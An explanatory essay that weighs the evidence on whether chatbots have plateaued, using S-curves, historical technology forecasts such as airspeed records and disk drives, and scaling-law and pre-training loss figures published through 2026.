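# Are Chatbots Reaching a Plateau? The Evidence, and What S-Curves Can Say About AI Progress

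## What does it mean to say that chatbots have stopped improving?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language, one at a time. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Some observers now argue that chatbots have reached a plateau, with each new version barely better than the last. Others point out that AI systems that write software or carry out long tasks keep advancing, often on the same models. Both sides use the S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "chatbot", "improving" and "slowing down".

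### How developers build a chatbot

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. A training procedure sets those strengths automatically, adjusting them a little whenever the network makes a mistake.

In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the network an enormous collection of text and train it to predict the next word. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court judgment requires some knowledge of chemistry or law, so the model acquires broad knowledge from this simple task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much good at answering questions.

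Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward can come from people, who compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. It can also come from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, though no such check exists for tasks like writing a letter of condolence.

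The company then builds a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and filters. So when ChatGPT seems to get better or worse, the cause may be a new model or only a change in which model the product uses.

### Reasoning models and inference compute

For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced another way to improve models with o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model and one of the first reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to work through a problem at length before it answers. The model writes out its work in text called a chain of thought, where it can split a problem into steps, drop an approach that fails and correct its mistakes.

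The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, rejected the first two because neither has much to do with height or drowning, and settled on the coffee bean.

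Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model, as opposed to training it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows how much it can raise accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Accuracy climbed steadily with more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, but OpenAI plotted both on a logarithmic scale. Each step along that axis multiplies the computing power, so each further gain of the same size required a larger increase in computing power than the last.

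The improvement was also uneven from the start. When OpenAI had people compare unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for those tasks could have tried both models that month and correctly concluded that o1-preview was no improvement for their purposes.

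### One model, two uses

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, gives it the goal and a list of possible actions. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the job is done or the agent gets stuck.

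A coding tool may run on exactly the same model as a chatbot. Harvard Agentic Science, a guide for researchers, explains that Claude Code and Codex share their underlying models with the Claude and ChatGPT websites but can read and write files and run commands. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, gave an example in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked Claude Code to turn GPT-1, an early language model made up of 117 million numbers, into a set of printed books. In about an hour, with a couple of suggestions from him, it laid out 80 volumes, designed the covers, and built and launched a website that took payments. It was running Claude Opus 4.6, which his readers could also have used as a chatbot.

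When a chatbot and an agent use the same model, they have the same underlying ability, which complicates the idea that chatbots have stalled while agents improve rapidly. If agents are improving faster, either the newer models' extra ability matters only on long jobs, or part of the agents' progress comes from the harness. Both are probably true to some degree, and measuring agent performance alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

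### Ability, perception and use

"Chatbots have reached a plateau" can mean that the models have stopped getting more capable, that users no longer notice the gains, or that the number of users has stopped rising. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose 4,000 people in a town use a chatbot, nearly all of them for recipes, letters and homework, which it already handles well. Its maker releases a version that solves twice as many research problems in chemistry but is no better at recipes. The chatbot's ability has risen, but only a handful of chemists can tell. Meanwhile, another thousand people sign up because their neighbours have. If the maker had instead left the model unchanged for a year, its ability would have stayed flat, yet the number of users could still have grown, and a redesigned app might have convinced existing users that the answers had improved. If everyone in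 town who wants a chatbot already has one, the number of users will stay the same no matter how much the answers improve or how clearly people notice.

People often switch between these claims in public argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, makes a claim about ability in Prospect's *Chatbots may not keep getting better*. He suggests that AI may be following an S-curve, citing the modest improvement between recent generations of ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, discusses the latest edition of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, which found that scaling (making models bigger and training them on more data with more computing power) is hitting limits. That finding is about one method, and ability could keep rising through another.

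*AI language bots tell us what to think* (2025), an article in the popular science magazine BBC Science Focus, mixes evidence about use and perception with a question about ability. It discusses whether AI is as intelligent as it will ever be, and cites a report that more than half of Britons had never used a chatbot, as well as the disappointment that met GPT-5. The first is about use and the second about perception, so neither measures ability. The magazine attributes the disappointment largely to marketing that had promised something superhuman. Eleanor Watson, an AI ethics engineer interviewed for the article, called the plateau an illusion that arises because most people meet AI only through consumer chatbots. That is a plausible account of perception, but her further claim that the underlying technology is improving exponentially needs measurements, and the article provides none.

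There is better evidence that chatbots can improve without users noticing. In July 2026 Mollick advised readers of One Useful Thing that the free default models were all "good enough" for a recipe, a letter or a low-stakes question, but that for medical or legal worries they should pay for the strongest model they could get. If last year's model already answered a question well enough, users may see no improvement when a better model answers it. Many people also never use the better model. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick replies that followed in May, scores 143.6, about level with Google's best model of March 2025, so a person who used only Instant had missed roughly a year of progress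 in the best models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a press briefing in August 2025 that "the models have already saturated the chat use case." The remark is ambiguous. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* took it to mean that chatbot capability may have plateaued. It could also mean that the models are already good enough for what people ask of chatbots, which would be compatible with any amount of progress elsewhere.

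Claims about chatbot use can easily mislead by treating one product's figures as representative of the whole field. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's monthly users grew by 5% between August and November 2025, while Gemini's grew by about 30%. Both already had hundreds of millions of monthly users.

### The logistic function

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food and space:

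y = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here y is the quantity that grows, t is time, and e is a constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, which y approaches but never reaches. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint t0 is the time when y reaches half the ceiling, because at t = t0 the exponent is zero, so e^0 = 1 and y = K/2.

Well before the midpoint, the term e^(-r(t - t0)) is so large that the 1 added to it can be ignored, which leaves y ≈ K·e^(r(t - t0)). This is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. The table below compares the logistic and exponential curves for a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 1 per year.

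| Years from midpoint | Logistic value | Gain over the past year | Growth over the past year | Exponential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 169% | 1.8 |
| -3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 164% | 5.0 |
| -2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 151% | 13.5 |
| -1 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 126% | 36.8 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 86% | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 46% | 272 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 20% | 739 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 8% | 2,009 |

When the logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% above it, a gap that noisy data can easily hide. Doubling the ceiling, K, and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time also gives almost exactly the same curve early on, so early data provide very little information about where the ceiling is.

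The inflection point is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing. The slope of a logistic curve is r·y·(1 - y/K). The factor y pushes growth up, as in any exponential, and the factor in brackets is the share of the distance to the ceiling, K, that is still left. The slope is therefore proportional to y·(K - y). Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, and y and K - y always add up to K, so the slope peaks at y = K/2. This puts the inflection point at the curve's midpoint.

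In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit this same curve to data on AI agents. They call it a sigmoid and write it as γ·σ(δ1·d + δ2), where d is a model's release date. Their γ is the ceiling K, their δ1 is the growth rate r, and the midpoint is the date on which δ1·d + δ2 equals zero.

### What "slowing down" can mean

People say that chatbots have stopped improving when their growth rate falls, when their absolute gains stay constant, or when they truly plateau. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, as the fourth column of the table shows, even while the yearly gains are still getting bigger. A falling growth rate is therefore very weak evidence that a ceiling is near.

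ChatGPT's audience shows that these senses can lead to different conclusions. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million in October, 900 million in February 2026 and close to a billion by July. The audience therefore grew by about 50 million a month up to October, then 25 million, then about 20 million. The monthly growth rate fell from roughly 9% to 3% to 2%. Growth slowed sharply in the autumn of 2025, but the absolute gain has been fairly steady since then. The audience is still adding about 20 million people a month, so it has not reached a plateau. OpenAI's missed target doesn't show one either, since a company can fall short of its own forecast while growing very fast.

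The ECI is a clearer example of constant gain. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, along a straight line, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Percentage gains would be meaningless here because the index's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. The straight line doesn't show whether progress is about to slow, because a logistic curve is also nearly straight around its midpoint, where the table has two successive gains of 23.1.

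A plateau is a lasting slowdown to near-zero improvement on a stated measure. While a slowdown is happening, it is hard to establish that it will last. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023. Almost a year later, the best model on the list, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5, a difference far inside the margin of error. The index had been flat for eleven months as of February 2024, but by the end of that year o1 had reached 142.7.

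## How well have S-curves described and predicted earlier technologies?

Business strategists used S-curves long before anyone applied them to chatbots. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. His curve describes how well a technology performs. The spread of a technology among its users often follows an S-curve too, but for different reasons.

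### Rising and falling returns to effort

Foster plotted performance against engineering effort rather than time. Murray (2008), in *Managing Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, a lecture course at MIT, explains the shape of the curve. At first, engineers are still learning the field and many of their experiments fail, so a year of work brings little improvement. Once they settle on an overall design, they can focus on narrower, better-defined problems, and each year of work brings more improvement. Eventually the design reaches a physical limit, such as the power of the wind for sailing ships. Further work then brings less and less improvement, until someone switches to a design with a higher limit and starts a new curve.

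Murray's main example is phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical used in paint thickeners and soft plastics. Between 1940 and 1958, chemists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other firms spent about 100 person-years on better ways to make it from naphthalene, and performance improved steadily. Between 1958 and 1972 they spent another 70 person-years and achieved very little, and then progress stopped. Effort per year was almost the same in both periods (about 5.6 and 5 person-years), so a loss of interest can't explain much of the slowdown.

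The successor was a different raw material, orthoxylene. A pound of it gives 1.4 pounds of the product, compared with 1.2 for naphthalene. But orthoxylene was too expensive until the early 1960s, when advances in oil refining made more of it available. Predicting when the switch would happen therefore required knowledge of oil refining as well as the naphthalene curve.

### Disk drives and the limit that moved

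Progress plotted against time looks different from progress plotted against effort whenever the amount of effort changes. Clayton Christensen, later famous for his theory of disruptive innovation, published two papers on this in 1992, using the history of computer disk drives. Murray reproduces a result from the first: between 1970 and 1989, the amount of data that manufacturers could fit on a given area of disk grew by about 34% a year, with very little variation. That is roughly a 260-fold increase over 19 years, with no sign of an S-curve. When Christensen plotted the same improvement against engineering effort, the gain per unit of effort was rising.

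An S-curve that plots performance against effort therefore doesn't show when a technology will reach any point on the curve. An industry that gets less out of each engineer can keep up its pace by hiring more of them, and one that loses its funding will slow down while its technology is still far below any physical limit.

Firms also disagreed about where the limits were. IBM moved quickly to new kinds of components, and Murray counts four radical sources of improvement at IBM for every three incremental ones. Hewlett-Packard kept improving the components it had, with four incremental sources for every radical one. How much a component could be improved depended partly on who was working on it. A forecast can even cause the slowdown it predicts, because a firm that believes a component is near its limit will move its engineers elsewhere.

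Whether an S-curve flattens also depends on what it measures. Over these years the industry replaced ferrite read/write heads with thin-film ones, and 14-inch disks with 8-inch and then 5.25-inch ones. A curve fitted to ferrite heads could have flattened while disk drives as a whole kept improving. Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) adds that newcomers had an advantage over established firms when the architecture changed, as with a smaller drive, but not when only a component did. An established firm that tracked its own component curves could therefore miss the architectural changes that favored newcomers.

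### Smooth curves against irregular steps

Naphthalene is a textbook example of an S-curve, but one example can't show how common the pattern is. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested it much more broadly in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, using performance records for 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. The records contain 804 yearly observations, each giving the performance of the best product on sale, in units such as lumens per watt for lamps.

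They then held back the data from the last five years, 2005 to 2009, fitted several models to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened. Three of the models were S-curves: the logistic function and the related Bass and Gompertz curves. Another repeated the last known value. The researchers also tested a model of their own, Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps.

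| Model | Median error (logarithmic) | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |

The last column converts the errors into ratios, so 1.31 means a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.31. The logistic curve was clearly more accurate than the exponential, but less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers estimate that incandescent bulbs went almost 20 years on average between improvements and gas-discharge lamps 14, so five years without any change was ordinary. Magnetic storage, at the other extreme, improved about every 15 months.

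The S-curve's lead over the exponential also disappeared when Sood and colleagues gave the models more information, such as the year a technology was introduced and the number of its competitors. The exponential's error fell to 0.30, while the logistic's rose slightly to 0.31. Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13. Some caution is warranted because Sood and colleagues developed Step And Wait themselves, and because all 25 forecasts cover the same five years, which included a deep recession. Still, the smooth curves' poor results are consistent with the raw records.

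Sood and Tellis describe technological improvement as sporadic, with many periods of no progress followed by spurts. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which kept improving every few years. Then a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in front. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve during the stagnation would have found what looked like a firm upper limit on their performance.

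In one case the predicted slowdown did arrive. For monitors built on cathode-ray tubes, the bulky glass screens that flat panels replaced, the logistic model with the additional information missed the resolution of 2005 to 2009 by about 1%, while the exponential missed by about 40%. Liquid-crystal screens had first overtaken the tubes in 1996, lost the lead again for a few years and regained it decisively in 2001. The S-curve correctly predicted the levelling off, but the tubes may have stopped improving because manufacturers no longer had a reason to invest in them. This success was also picked after the event from 25 technologies, and the logistic gave the best forecast, or tied for it, on five of them.

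### Airspeed, a chain of curves that ended

If successive designs each have their own S-curve, overall performance can keep climbing for as long as someone finds a successor. The record for the fastest aircraft is a good example because the chain is long and it did eventually stop. These are selected official records from Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records*:

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) | Average gain per year since previous row |
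|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 | |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin | Piston | 204 | 24 |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 429 | 22 |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 | 26 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 | 10 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 | 34 |
| August 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Jet | 1,323 | 35 |
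| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 | 207 |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 | 18 |

Piston aircraft got faster at a fairly even pace until the mid-1930s, when progress slowed. A propeller's tips move faster than the aircraft, and the propeller quickly loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound. In 2017 a piston aircraft reached 855 km/h, just 100 km/h more than the 1939 record. Piston aircraft had clearly plateaued, but the overall speed record more than quadrupled after 1939 because jets have no propeller.

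Airspeed records rose unevenly even within the jet era. In March 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,822 km/h, about 500 km/h above the previous record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that this flight equaled 19 years of progress at the earlier pace. Records had risen by an average of 26 km/h a year before the flight, and they rose by an average of 208 km/h a year from then until 1965.

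Extrapolation would have failed badly at both the start and the end of this burst. A forecaster in August 1955 who extended the earlier pace would have predicted about 1,600 km/h for May 1965, less than half the actual figure. One who extended the new pace from May 1965 would have predicted about 5,700 km/h for July 1976, when the SR-71 set a record of 3,530 km/h that still stands fifty years later.

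In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander treats the last stage of this history as the limit of ramjets. A ramjet is a jet engine that compresses incoming air using the aircraft's forward speed instead of a rotating compressor. The label is debatable. The SR-71's engines worked partly like ramjets at top speed, but the official record is in the turbojet group, according to the military equipment website Military Machine.

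The ceiling of about 3,500 km/h also applies only to crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines. According to *Aircraft Speed Records*, the rocket-powered X-15A-2 had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004 with an air-breathing engine. Since faster flight was possible, Alexander's other explanation, that nobody had enough economic reason to pay for the next step, is more convincing.

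Airliner speeds levelled off much earlier. They were almost flat from 1960 onwards, including years when the speed record was climbing faster than ever. The cruising speed of propeller airliners had risen from about 100 to 300 knots over 20 years, according to the UN climate panel's report *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*. The first commercial jets flew at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s, and most of the jet fleet of the late 1990s flew at about 500 knots (930 km/h).

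### Forecasts of a slowdown that came too early

Forecasters have often predicted the end of growth too soon because they know it must end somewhere. One of Alexander's examples is solar power. He reproduces a chart by the researcher A.E. Hoekstra that compares actual solar installations with the projections in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The projections repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off or dipping slightly, but installations kept growing.

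The agency projected that annual solar installations would level off, which would still leave total capacity rising in a straight line. In each edition, it therefore put the inflection point of total capacity at about the present, but it did not predict that solar power would stop growing. The agency also presents its projections as scenarios based on stated assumptions about government policy. Part of the error may lie in those assumptions rather than in its view of the technology, though a reader who used the scenarios as forecasts would have been wrong either way.

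Alexander also gives the example of falling birth rates. In countries where they were falling, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow, but rates kept falling at the same pace. The forecasters were right that the decline has to flatten eventually, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, but they expected it to start slowing too soon. Alexander thinks it may have flattened in South Korea in 2025, while rates in Chile and Colombia were still falling.

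These cases are weaker evidence about forecasts in general than they seem, because Alexander presents them as a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", a collection of failures, and doesn't count the times when a predicted slowdown arrived on schedule. A forecaster who always expects growth to continue will also often be wrong. Sood and colleagues tested every technology for which they had enough data, and in their basic comparison the exponential did worst of the models in the table above.

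### What a forecaster needs to know about the ceiling

Epidemics are easier. A forecaster who knows how many people can catch a disease has an upper limit for the total number of cases before the outbreak has got far. That changes the mathematics. With the ceiling K known, only the growth rate r and the midpoint t0 of the logistic function are left to find, and its formula becomes

ln(y / (K - y)) = r(t - t0)

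The right-hand side is a straight line in time, so two accurate early measurements are enough to find both r and t0 for a given ceiling. Suppose a quantity is 1.8 one year and 4.7 the next. The midpoint comes three years after the second measurement if the ceiling is 100, and nearly four years after if it is 200. Early data barely distinguish one ceiling from another, so the forecaster has to find the ceiling from other evidence.

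For phthalic anhydride, the ceiling can be calculated from chemistry. A molecule of naphthalene has ten carbon atoms and a molecule of the product has eight, so two are always wasted. Comparing the weights of the molecules gives a maximum of about 1.16 pounds of product per pound of naphthalene, and about 1.39 per pound of orthoxylene. A chemist could have worked out both ceilings in 1940, before most of the research.

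Such a calculation gives the limit of only one design. An engineer in 1939 who was right about the limit of propellers could still have been wrong about the airspeed record because he didn't know jet engines were coming. A forecaster also needs to know whether anyone will pay for the next design, as the record after 1976 shows.

When nobody understands the process well enough for this, Alexander recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend t years old ends within the next s years is s / (t + s). The rule doesn't assume knowledge that forecasters lack, but its result depends heavily on the start date they choose. In May 1965 a forecaster could have dated the rise in airspeed from the first official record in 1906, the first official jet record in 1945 or the Fairey Delta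 2 in 1956. Those dates would have given chances of 8%, 20% and 35% that the rise would end within five years. The next and last record, set eleven years later, was only 6% faster.

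## Has making language models bigger run into diminishing returns?

Researchers have measured how a language model's predictions improve as developers spend more on training it, though nobody can calculate a ceiling for language models as a chemist could for phthalic anhydride. The measured relationship is called a scaling law. In late 2024, the idea that chatbots had reached a plateau spread largely as a claim that the scaling law had stopped holding.

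### What a scaling law predicts

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the standard score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to "chocolate" after the first three words. A probability of 50% scores 0.69, and 5% scores 3.0. The average score over a long test text is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

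Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network, and the smallest had 768. When size and data grew together, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (C0 / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training, and C0 is a constant that depends on the text and how the tokenizer splits it. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, an 11% cut. The table starts from a loss of 100 to make the percentages easy to read.

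| Training compute | Loss | Fall since previous row | Extra compute for that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 7.7 | 9,000 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. A developer who wants to cut the loss by 11% every year has to use ten times as much compute each year as the year before. Even if the price of a calculation fell by 30% a year, the developer's spending would still have to grow sevenfold annually.

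Returns therefore diminish from the first row of the table. The formula isn't an S-curve, because it has no early stage in which gains speed up and so no inflection point. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend in their largest runs, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They reported these diminishing returns in 2020 and encouraged developers to build bigger models. Only larger runs that improved less than the formula predicts would be evidence of a new slowdown.

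According to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024), several teams later got a better fit by adding a constant to the formula, a floor below which the loss can't go. Some text is unpredictable, such as the name a novelist picks for a minor character. With a floor, extra compute only reduces the part of the loss above it. If the table had a floor of 60, the first tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 4.4 instead of 10.9 at the same exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of some experiments, since the exponent also varies between set-ups.

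### Orion and GPT-5

In November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg reported that new models from Google and Anthropic were late or below internal expectations. Both outlets relied on unnamed insiders and gave no measurements that outsiders could check.

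Sam Altman replied on X that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 paper, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he had no theoretical proof that scaling would continue, only the experience of seeing it continue despite many predictions that it would stop. He thought developers could probably get around a shortage of data. Neither man gave numbers, and both were running companies that needed investors to pay for larger training runs.

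OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then the company already had a reasoning model, o1, and GPT-4.5 drew attention mostly for its high price.

Expectations were far higher for GPT-5, released in August 2025, partly because of its name. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a blog post accompanying his New Yorker article on the subject, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2025) wrote that the model was slightly better for some purposes and worse for others. One early reviewer found GPT-5 "hard to complain about", while Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming." More than 4,000 users signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back.

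Newport attributed the large leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenAI's use of bigger models and more pre-training text. After GPT-4, companies kept scaling up but saw smaller gains. From the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training, which Newport compared to tuning a car that the factory has already built. He expected this to bring gains on particular tasks and somewhat better products, but no more leaps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, even though the newer models had higher test scores.

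A petition for GPT-4o is evidence that users liked it, perhaps as much for its manner as for its ability. Newport's technical explanation was a claim about pre-training that nobody outside the companies could test at the time.

### OpenAI's loss figures

That changed in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants developers to track loss and use it in shared safety standards, and published the measurements as a first step. The measurements are of base models, before any post-training, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase.

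overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so the insiders of 2024 were right that Orion (GPT-4.5) was a smaller step.

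It is harder to tell whether the 0.034 improvement was smaller than the scaling law predicts. With the 2020 exponent, a run with ten times GPT-4's compute would have reached about 0.81, well below GPT-4.5's figure. But that exponent was measured on web pages with much smaller models, and OpenAI's chart shows dates but not compute. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much compute the improvement took.

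The figures support Newport's account of what happened next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. GPT-5 was therefore probably a poor test of whether making models bigger still helps. It came out six months after GPT-4.5 and before GPT-5.2, and if its base model resembled the one in GPT-5.2, it predicted text less well than GPT-4.5.

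Pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models for METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. By late 2026 OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76. With the 2020 exponent, reaching that loss by increasing compute alone would take about 37 times as much compute as GPT-4 used.

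gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the acceleration to OpenAI finally scaling up pre-training after failing to do so for two years. On this account, the company solved its technical problems, applied two years of accumulated research all at once, and used computing power for which it had previously had no worthwhile run. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation. If gw is right, the flat stretch before 2026 isn't evidence of diminishing returns, because OpenAI hadn't completed a larger run whose returns could be measured. The steep stretch that followed would also be partly catch-up, and therefore a poor guide to the pace of progress in 2027.

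The chart itself may not measure progress accurately. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to guess, so a model that predicts the code equally well will show a loss about 5% higher. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is less than 1%, so an uncorrected change could easily hide real progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The test set is also all code, so a developer who adds more code to the training data will get a lower loss on it even if the model is no better at predicting novels.

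Despite these doubts, the 2026 figures are hard to reconcile with the view that pre-training is exhausted. Newport was largely right about the past at OpenAI, but the forecast he drew from it has held up poorly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, credits work on pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. Astra solved 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, compared with 83% for OpenAI's previous model. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Yet it scored 61.2 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor, so someone who looked only at that index could still reach Newport's conclusion.

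### How much recent progress came from larger runs

Stanford's AI100 study, published in the same month as OpenAI's figures, found that scaling is hitting limits, according to Sarah Constantin's summary. This could mean that each further gain takes a far larger increase in scale than the last, which follows from the 2020 formula. It could also mean that larger runs have stopped improving predictions. OpenAI's figures for 2026 are evidence against this second reading, though they don't separate the effect of size from that of better methods.

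Anthropic's figures suggest that better methods matter a great deal. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with Sam McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that improvements in algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of those models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that count includes reinforcement learning, and Anthropic said many of the models used "considerably less".

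Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than about five times as much compute as GPT-4. By the 2020 formula, five times the compute reduces the loss by only 8%.

Anthropic's statement applies only to "most" of its models, though. In a reply to backslashN, another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, notes that the statement is compatible with Anthropic's very largest models having used more than 10^26 operations, so the strongest model of the year could still owe a lot to size. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish, also now at Anthropic, similarly attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms but still called computing power an important foundation for AI research. Developers need it to find out which new methods work.

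In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out what such improvements consist of. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and better model designs the same effect as 3.7 times. The two were mostly independent, so together they matched the effect of about 44 times the compute, or nearly a doubling every year.

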